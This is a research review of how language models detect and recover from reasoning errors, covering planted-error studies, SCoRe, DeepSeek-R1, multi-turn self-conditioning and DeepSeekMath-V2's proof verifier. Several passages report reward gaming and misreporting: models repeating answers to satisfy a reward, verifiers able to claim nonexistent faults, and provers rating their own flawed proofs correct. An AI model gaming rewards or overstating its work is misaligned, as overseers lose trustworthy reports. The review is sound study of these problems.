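Models are more likely to recover from an error if the solution is still unfinished. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then planted an error in this text, for example by changing "1.5" to "15" or a multiplication to a division, and each model continued from the altered text. In another version, the models continued a solution that a different model had started. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that five of the models solved.

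| Model | No planted error | Error in its own beginning | Error in another model's beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The Llama and Qwen models had no special training to reason at length, yet they recovered from many of the errors. Sometimes they corrected the error explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's correct this and recalculate", and sometimes they continued with the right number without mentioning the error. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that ordinary models already have.

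Their results are compatible with Tsui's, although their paper sounds more optimistic. In their tests, Llama 3.3 70B still failed on more than half of the problems with a planted error. Tsui reports a blind spot of 69% for the same model on GSM8K, which means it fixed at most 31% of the errors in its finished replies. The higher recovery rate in the middle of a solution fits the idea that errors are harder to correct once the answer is finished, although the two studies planted different errors.

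QwQ's results suggest that whether a model checks its work can depend on the style of the text it is continuing. QwQ, an early reasoning model, recovered in two thirds of cases when it continued its own text, but in only a quarter when it continued another model's. Silver and colleagues read the outputs and found that QwQ often did not start its usual self-questioning after an opening in an unfamiliar style, while DeepSeek-R1 started it in either case.

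### Errors that the models made themselves

Planted errors may be easier to notice than the errors a model makes on its own, a serious drawback that Silver and colleagues also mention. Tsui tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using wrong answers the models had given to mathematics and factual questions. By definition, the models had left these errors uncorrected in their own replies, so Tsui could not calculate a blind spot. Tsui instead put the errors in a user's message, and the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions.

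For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding rate for errors planted in GSM8K solutions was 65.2%. Part of the gap is due to the difficulty of the problems. When Tsui left out two sets of olympiad-level problems, the rates for mathematics rose from 6–10% to 10–13%, still far below the rate for planted errors. Another possible reason is that whatever led the model to produce an error may also lead it to accept that error wherever it appears.

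Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, because a model might know enough to catch an error and still miss it in a user's message. But the range is also a fair estimate of the share that these models would correct if they treated their own text like a user's, so even a change that achieved this perfectly would repair only about one error in ten. The 64.5% figure shows that models fail to make corrections they could make, but it is weak evidence of how many of their real errors they could correct.

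### Missing examples in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People who write these examples normally fix their mistakes before submitting them, so the examples contain hardly any visible corrections. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In each of five ordinary training sets, the median example had none, and at least 95% of examples had no more than one. In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning models write much longer texts and "however" does not always introduce a correction. Still, the ordinary sets contain almost no examples of an answer changing direction.

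If models can correct their errors and lack only the habit, a small prompt should be enough to make them do it. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's average over the three sets rose from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

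However, every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" is always the right thing to write. The test cannot show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer, which is a real risk for small models. In Theron's experiments, signs of doubt after a correct step lowered the success rate of all four models.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models. At the end of the planted error, their activations differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or in the reply. When Tsui shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the "user" pattern, its success rate on GSM8K errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the role of the text affects correction. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some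 other way, perhaps because people often write it before reconsidering something.

Tsui tested the explanation most directly by adding the missing examples. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning texts containing corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the texts were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more mathematics.

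The percentage overstates the improvement somewhat, because the model also became worse at correcting errors in a user's message. On GSM8K, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The blind spot is calculated from the ratio of these two rates, so both changes reduced it. If the rate for the user's message had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

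### Can a model learn corrections late?

Tsui fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) had found that LoRA was not enough to teach correction. They trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, in which each quantity depends on others that the model must calculate first. The typical error was to begin calculating a quantity too early. They added such false starts to some of the training data, following each with a marker to go back and choose again.

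These corrections helped a great deal when they were in the training data from the beginning. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to about 94%, even though the models with corrections in their data were trained on the same amount of text and therefore on fewer problems. The best results came from data with a 50% chance of a false start at each step. The models trained on corrections rarely made the mistakes themselves. When the chance of a false start in the data was 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

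But when Ye and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a model on the corrections after training it only on error-free solutions, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Retraining all of its weights on enough examples did improve its accuracy. They concluded that developers should include corrections in the initial training.

The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction, while Llama had been trained on a large part of the internet, where writers sometimes correct themselves. Tsui's light training may have brought out an ability Llama already had. The researchers also measured different things. Tsui tested whether the model fixed planted errors, while Ye and colleagues tested whether their models solved more problems overall.

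Detecting errors was much easier than correcting them in the artificial problems. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model could calculate a given quantity yet. When a model trained on error-free solutions made a false start, the probe detected the error about 60% of the time, immediately after the model wrote the quantity's name. By then the model could not delete what it had written. The researchers used the probe to make the model try again after a suspected error, but this raised accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%. Retrying relied on chance to produce a better step, whereas the models trained on corrections had learned how to continue after an error.

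These results are relevant to the early argument over LeCun's formula because they show that a model can learn to recover from errors when its training data contain corrections. Collecting examples of every possible mistake would still be impractical for real problems. Reinforcement learning helps here because the model makes the mistakes itself.

### Rewarding a better second answer

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used this to teach Google's Gemini models to review their answers. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a problem, is told there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The training program compares both answers with the known solution, but the trained model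 must review its answers without that comparison.

They first tried to teach the same thing by imitation. For one method, STaR, they collected cases in which Gemini 1.5 Flash had corrected a wrong answer and trained the model on them. For another, they paired wrong answers with separately generated right ones. The table shows the results on MATH. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

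| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with unchanged right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why imitation did so little. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. In one test, it got better during training at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model could satisfy the training objective by giving the best first answer it could and then repeating it, often without any edits. Reinforcement learning removes the first problem, because the model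 always trains on its current errors. But when the researchers simply rewarded correct second answers, the model again learned to repeat its first answer.

SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first stage, the training rewards only the second answer and keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one:

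bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for the second answer is its score plus a bonus, which is α times the change in score from the first answer. If α is 2, correcting a wrong first answer gives a reward of 1 + 2 = 3, and replacing a right first answer with a wrong one gives 0 − 2 = −2. Repeating a right answer gives 1. Leaving out either the first stage of training or the bonus roughly halved the gain from review.

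Before SCoRe training, reviewing its own answers lowered Gemini's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points. After training, review raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. SCoRe therefore mostly taught Gemini when to leave an answer alone, which is what a strong solver needs from a check. On the programming test HumanEval, another Gemini model had more errors it could fix. After training, review raised that model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

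SCoRe also outperformed voting alone when both used the same number of solutions, a test that many earlier methods had failed. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 answers, each revised once by the model, raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision and warn that further rounds may help less.

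### Backtracking from rewards for final answers

A few months later, a simpler reward produced corrections within a single answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary text predictor with no examples of long reasoning. The company rewarded the model for correct final answers, checked by simple rules or by running code, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning or on whether the model corrected itself.

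For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training compared each one with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right responses more likely, including any false starts the model abandoned. If abandoning false starts leads to right answers more often than sticking with them, training makes the model abandon them more often.

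The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. Its use of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" increased five- to sevenfold. An intermediate version was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a later outside analysis, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders.

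DeepSeek-AI presents the sudden rise in the model's use of "wait" as a change in how it reasoned. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200, the company doubled the maximum response length, and accuracy and length both jumped. Longer responses have more room for every word, so the counts alone do not show that the model corrected a larger share of its errors. DeepSeek-R1's recovery from most planted errors is better evidence.

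SCoRe needed a special bonus to stop the model from repeating its first answer, but R1-Zero did not. A likely reason is that R1-Zero had no separate first answer. Its reward depended only on the end of the response, so the model was not penalized for writing something wrong and then retracting it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with several thousand readable examples and then combined further reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. It also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate the results, using about 800,000 examples. This training, called distillation, passed on much of the ability to recover from errors. In Tsui's tests, two distilled Llama models had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of comparable Llama models without this training. On two of the three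 test sets, the larger one did slightly better when the error was in its own reply than when it was in the user's message. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A reasoning model could correct an error in its working, often called a trace, or only in the final answer that follows. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the beginning of the trace, then compared both the trace and the final answer with the right answer. They tested Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

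The distilled R1 models usually did not correct the trace. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, they recovered silently, reaching a wrong conclusion in the trace but then giving the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. In one example of silent recovery, the 32-billion-parameter model concluded in its trace that the result was $20 but gave the correct final answer, $18. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, the models recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases, and recovered silently in 20.1% and 10.8%.

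Phan and colleagues interpret silent recovery as a hidden ability to detect errors. The model might instead ignore the trace and solve the problem again while writing the final answer. To test this, they hid the original question in one version and made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Silent recovery still occurred, including on new problems that the models could not have memorized. These tests make it unlikely that the models ignored the trace completely. However, a trace usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a model could still recalculate from those without identifying the error.

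The researchers also found a pattern of activations that distinguished silent recovery from ordinary correct answers. Strengthening it made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding errors in other solutions to mathematics problems, and weakening it made them worse. The gains on ordinary tests were small. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 63.3% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of one problem out of 30.

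Silent recovery matters to people who read traces to check a model's work. A check that rejected every answer whose trace reached a wrong conclusion would have rejected more than half of the distilled R1 models' answers on GSM8K, even though those answers were right. The trace also doesn't show where the correction happened, so a reader cannot judge whether the model had a good reason for the new answer. If a system passes the trace, instead of the final answer, to another model call, it passes on an error that the first model had, in effect, already fixed.

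These problems are much smaller when nobody has planted an error. In ordinary runs on the same two problem sets, the models silently recovered in at most 1.9% of all cases, partly because the traces were rarely wrong. Among the traces that reached a wrong conclusion, the published figures imply that between 0% and 11% led to a right answer, depending on the model and the set. So for these models, a wrong conclusion in an ordinary trace was a reliable sign of a wrong answer. As in Tsui's tests, the models recovered from far fewer of their own errors than of the planted ones.

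### Training on failed attempts

If planted errors are unlike a model's own, it makes sense to train recovery on real failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) did this with two distilled R1 models. Each model attempted about 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times. The researchers cut the failed attempts off halfway and had the model continue each one five times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and trained the model to produce them, without training it on the faulty beginnings. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 2025 AIME and on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

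| Training | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, Minerva | 14B model, AIME | 14B model, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 43.8 |
| Correct solutions only | 34.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| Recovery from failed attempts | 37.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 50.7 |

Recovery training did better in every case, but by only 1 to 3 points. Some of that gain may have other causes. The recovery examples come only from problems that the model had failed at least once, so they are probably harder on average than the ordinary solutions. Nobody checked whether the first half of each failed attempt contained an error, so in some cases the model may just have learned to continue from correct steps.

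Chen and colleagues also claim that their method keeps improving with more data, while training on correct solutions stops working. With 10,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2025 AIME after recovery training and 30.0% after training on correct solutions. But the recovery examples included a second round, made from continuations that had failed in the first. Without that second round, the score was 33.3%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the hardest cases, which supports learning from failures but not the claim that any recovery data is enough. Mixing recovery examples with correct solutions gave the best results on most tests.

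### Whether written rechecks change the answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "let me double-check", but the phrase does not show that the check did anything. In Chen and colleagues' counts from solutions to the 2024 AIME, the model trained on correct solutions and the one trained on recovery wrote "let me verify" and "let me double-check" about equally often. The recovery model more often wrote "I was wrong" (88 times, compared with 60) and "reconsider" (66 times, compared with 29). This suggests that many checks confirm what the model has already written, and that recovery training increased the number of revisions rather than the number of checks. The counts do not show how many of the revisions were correct.

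Phan and colleagues used planted errors partly because they found few natural corrections to study. In the ordinary runs they examined, right answers usually came from traces that were correct throughout, and wrong answers from traces in which the error persisted to the end. Most rechecks in those runs therefore cannot have changed the result. But the problems were fairly easy for these models, so there was usually nothing to correct. The researchers also did not count the rechecks.

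Further checking does change answers when there is an error that the model can recognize. Phan and colleagues planted errors and then added "Wait" each time a model tried to end its trace, which made it continue reasoning. Accuracy rose for all four models on both sets of mathematics problems and on BIG-Bench Mistake. Strengthening the activation pattern for silent recovery raised accuracy further at every number of added "Waits", so the extra written checking had not fully used the models' ability to detect the errors.

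## A running sum over many turns

In the tests with planted errors, a model usually faced one mistake in one problem. Over a long task, many of a model's own mistakes can collect in its context. Sinha and colleagues measured how these mistakes affect later steps, using a task so simple that a model can't fail it through ignorance or poor planning.

### The task

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The dictionary provides all the knowledge the task requires, and the user's sequence of words provides the plan. The table shows three turns with values from the paper's sample prompt.

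| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |

The researchers first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking switched off. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. By the horizon formula, its error rate averaged at least 4.5% per turn, so it must have become less reliable after the first turn. Larger models in each family lasted longer, even though some of the smaller ones were already almost perfect on a single turn.

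Replies in the wrong format also counted as errors. Sinha and colleagues found that these caused few of the failures except in Qwen3-8B, which tended to write out the sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", when the prompt allowed only the total.

The models made almost no errors over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When the user gave them the numbers and they only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

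### Rewriting the history

The two likely reasons why accuracy fell from turn to turn were that the context was getting longer and that it was filling up with wrong totals. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with totals that had a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier totals are correct, any decline since the first turn comes from the length of the context. Any further decline as the share of wrong totals rises must come from the errors, because the length has not changed.

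Both effects appeared. The second, self-conditioning, is a rise in a model's error rate caused by having its own earlier errors in its context. It differs from snowballing because the model doesn't have to justify a wrong total, and the next addition is just as easy whether the total is the correct 57 or a mistaken 67.

With a correct history, the larger models DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, so size had largely removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns. But their accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of learning from examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong totals acts as a set of examples of the task done badly, and larger models are better at continuing patterns, even when the patterns are wrong.

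The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that task difficulty may partly explain why errors occur together in recorded runs. The rewritten histories avoid this problem because the researchers chose the error rate.

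### Attempts to remove self-conditioning

Thinking before each answer worked best. When Sinha and colleagues switched thinking on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. They offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers rather than plausible continuations, and the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the traces they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models don't need those answers in this task, because all the words are still in the context and they can add up the numbers again.

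Gemma 3 models without that training, when prompted to reason step by step, still made more errors if their history contained flawed reasoning. This result is less certain because the researchers had to generate the flawed reasoning with a program.

They also tried three other remedies:

- **Self-verification.** A prompt told the model to check its previous total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma models early on, but the checks filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
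- **Majority voting.** Gemma 3 12B answered each turn several times, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have taken. Voting among the answers helped only slightly. All the samples read the same faulty history, so they probably shared many errors.
- **A sliding window.** The model saw only the most recent turns. The fewer it saw, the longer it kept the total correct.

The window works here because the model needs only the latest total. In most tasks, a later step may depend on something from much earlier. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes a more flexible version, in which a model learns to replace its long context with summaries, on the grounds that it reasons more reliably when its context is short. But a summary can keep a wrong result and leave out the working that would have revealed the error.

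Thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of error in the conversation history. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into a conversation, either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked the same question again. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, and report performance drops of 38% on spatial problems and 40% on coding. This test is harsher than the running sum in one respect, because the wrong answer is a ready-made reply to the repeated question, while an old total is never the answer to the next turn. In small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Reinforcement learning on conversations with artificial errors improved such models by 43–60% compared with the same training without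 the errors.

### How far models get

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. None of the models tested without written reasoning could add up more than six. With thinking, the leading models of 2025 did far better. The last column shows the error rate that the horizon formula implies.

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors |
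|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These figures come from models that have since been replaced, and no one seems to have published a rerun on the newer ones. Several studies from 2026 measured related abilities, with mixed results.

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, published in May, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count the identical symbols in a list. Each counted exactly up to some limit and then abruptly began to guess, often choosing round numbers such as 500. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens but often had about the same limit. In a harder task, counting matching records in a nested structure, the best model reached 416. Reasoning probably helps more with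 the running sum because a model can copy out each word and its number as it goes, whereas it can easily lose its place in a row of identical symbols.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code in 64 rounds. This took 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next in the right order. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code (62%) got it right, which implies an error rate of about 0.25% per call. However, another 71 runs produced no code. The researchers had aborted some of these during development, but many looped or stopped early, so 62% overstates the model's reliability.

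Without its reasoning from previous calls, gpt-oss-120b usually failed within the first 24 calls, the opposite of what the Qwen3 results would suggest. The difference may be that the Qwen3 models had only one kind of step to repeat, while gpt-oss-120b had to keep its place in a procedure with several. Moving the same reasoning into the model's visible replies did not help, so the failure may also depend on the format the model learned in training.

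*LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems that combine steps leading models can do individually into chains of reasoning tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens long. GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems when the benchmark came out, and stronger models have appeared since. The problems also require planning, so the low score may not come only from errors in carrying out a known procedure.

### Which part of a long task fails

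A single accuracy figure can hide that parts of a task fail for different reasons. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a 400-step task separately. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

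On the first machine, the rate of first errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Errors in processing the current record stayed below 0.5% per step, and the counter was right in all 8,000 steps. Part of the rise came from repeats of codes that the model had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in a run. The model also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in the first 200 steps of the 20 runs and 39 times in the second 200.

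Self-conditioning does not seem to explain all of this. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The late figure is based on only five errors, but a similar rise appeared on the second machine.

The counter had been perfect, but it failed in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. Errors in processing the current record hardly changed. Inserting a list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but also made the counter fail in every run. In another test, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's replies, around step 100. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When the correct count appeared before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps.

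The reminder also had to be repeated. With irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 200-step runs, but in none when the correct count accompanied every record. Giving the correct count once, after the first error, kept the counter right to the end in only 4 of 15 runs.

Sinha and colleagues' running total failed much sooner than Serval's counter, but it required looking up a word and adding a two-digit number, which is harder than adding 1. The model can keep a counter like Serval's going by continuing the pattern in its own replies, so it had no way of detecting that the pattern had shifted by 10.

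### Passing a total to a fresh call

An earlier error can affect a later step in two ways. It can make the model more likely to miscalculate, which is called self-conditioning, or it can supply a wrong number to a correct calculation. A fresh subcall that doesn't see the earlier errors avoids only self-conditioning.

Suppose a program uses a new call for each turn of the running sum and gives it only the total so far and the next number. If the second call returned 67 instead of 57, the third receives 67 and −64 and correctly returns 3. Nothing in its input indicates that the total should be −7. The third call could find the mistake if it also received the earlier words, but only by repeating the earlier additions.

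Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, studied a task where each step combined a new number with two earlier results. The software cleared the model's context after every step and passed on only the most recent results. In one run of 64 steps, the model gave 45 wrong answers. In 19 cases a result it needed was missing, and in 26 it used an earlier result that was already wrong. None of the wrong answers came from a new calculation error. In a separate recall task, supplying the missing result raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100% for all four models tested, while supplying an irrelevant value of the same length left it at 0%.

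Pai and Xian found the same limit when they replaced their exact tools with fresh model calls and took the majority of three answers for each operation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors. But if the main model had passed on a wrong number, the run failed even when they corrected every later operation.

Passing on the full history instead can also cause errors. *When Context Changes* (2026) gave frontier reasoning models long records of operations, some of which had been aborted and should have had no effect. The models had trouble working out the current state from the complete record, but found it much easier to use a correct snapshot of that state. A short handover therefore helps if the state in it comes from a reliable source, such as a program.

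For agents, the error may also persist outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks such as filling in a weekly plan after another model had entered a wrong value. With the original record of the work, they got 50% of the next few unfinished entries right. When the researchers corrected the value in the record but not in the plan, accuracy fell to 44%. A note identifying the mistake and giving the right value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. Most of that gain was on the entry the note named, and a real system often would not know the right value to put in the note.

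In a second test, the record included a true or false report of whether an earlier database change had succeeded. When the change had failed, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks to 28%, from 45% with a true report of failure. When the change had added an entry, a false report of failure led Claude Sonnet 5 to add it again in about half of its runs.

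## Provers trained with a proof checker

DeepSeek-R1 learned to abandon false starts through rewards for correct final answers, but this method doesn't work for proofs, because good and bad proofs both end with the statement to be proved. Training a model to write proofs requires a verifier that checks the reasoning. If the verifier is good enough, the model may also learn to check its own work in the same way.

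### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Verifiers are older than reasoning models. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and a second model, trained to predict whether a solution reached the right answer, picked the best one. This is outcome scoring, in which the training labels depend only on the final answer. A program can easily produce such labels, but it will also mark a solution correct if it gets 12 by adding 5 and 7 when the problem called for multiplying 3 by 4.

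In step scoring, each step of a solution gets its own label. Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 such labels from people in 2023. Their verifier estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. When it chose among many solutions to problems from MATH, 78% of its choices were right, compared with 72% for a verifier trained on outcomes. Step scores also show where a solution went wrong, but labeling steps takes far more work than labeling outcomes.

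*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines features of both. Its verifier gives a proof a single score but must also describe the faults that justify the score.

### The training loop

DeepSeek's developers found that when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model in four stages to assess its own proofs more accurately.

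First, they trained the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis and predict the score, with the reward

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − mathematicians' score|

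If the verifier gives 0.5 to a proof that the mathematicians scored 0, it earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could receive the full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if the fault it reported did not exist. In the second stage, mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. The real improvement may be smaller, because the meta-verifier supplied these ratings and the training had optimized the verifier to get high ones.

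The third stage trained the prover, which writes a proof and then an assessment of it in the verifier's format. Its reward is

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of own score) × (quality of own assessment)

The accuracy term uses the same formula as before, with the verifier's score in place of the mathematicians'. The quality term is the meta-verification rating. The table shows the rewards when that rating is 1.

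| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success, and the highest reward for finding and fixing the fault before it finishes. But the rule doesn't reward caution. If a proof is either right or fatally flawed, falsely claiming success and falsely admitting failure both lower the reward by 0.24. The prover therefore does best by giving full marks to any proof it considers more likely right than wrong, even if it is only 60% sure. Reporting a vague suspicion brings an even lower reward, because an assessment that fails to name the real fault gets a low quality rating.

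The fourth stage produced labels for harder proofs. As the prover improved, its errors became more subtle, so the verifier could miss them in a single reading and mathematicians needed longer to find them. The developers therefore generated many independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked several times each analysis that reported a fault. If it confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported fault, the proof received 1. The developers sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. This procedure completely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

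The procedure relies on two facts: confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and repeated readings find more faults. If a single reading has a 10% chance of spotting a fault, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of fault at all, a proof with only that kind of fault gets a label of 1, and the next round of training trains the verifier to rate such proofs as correct.

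### Results with and without refinement

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested, in single attempts at 91 problems of roughly the level of China's national high school league. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the attempts, which may favor a prover trained on that verifier's scores.

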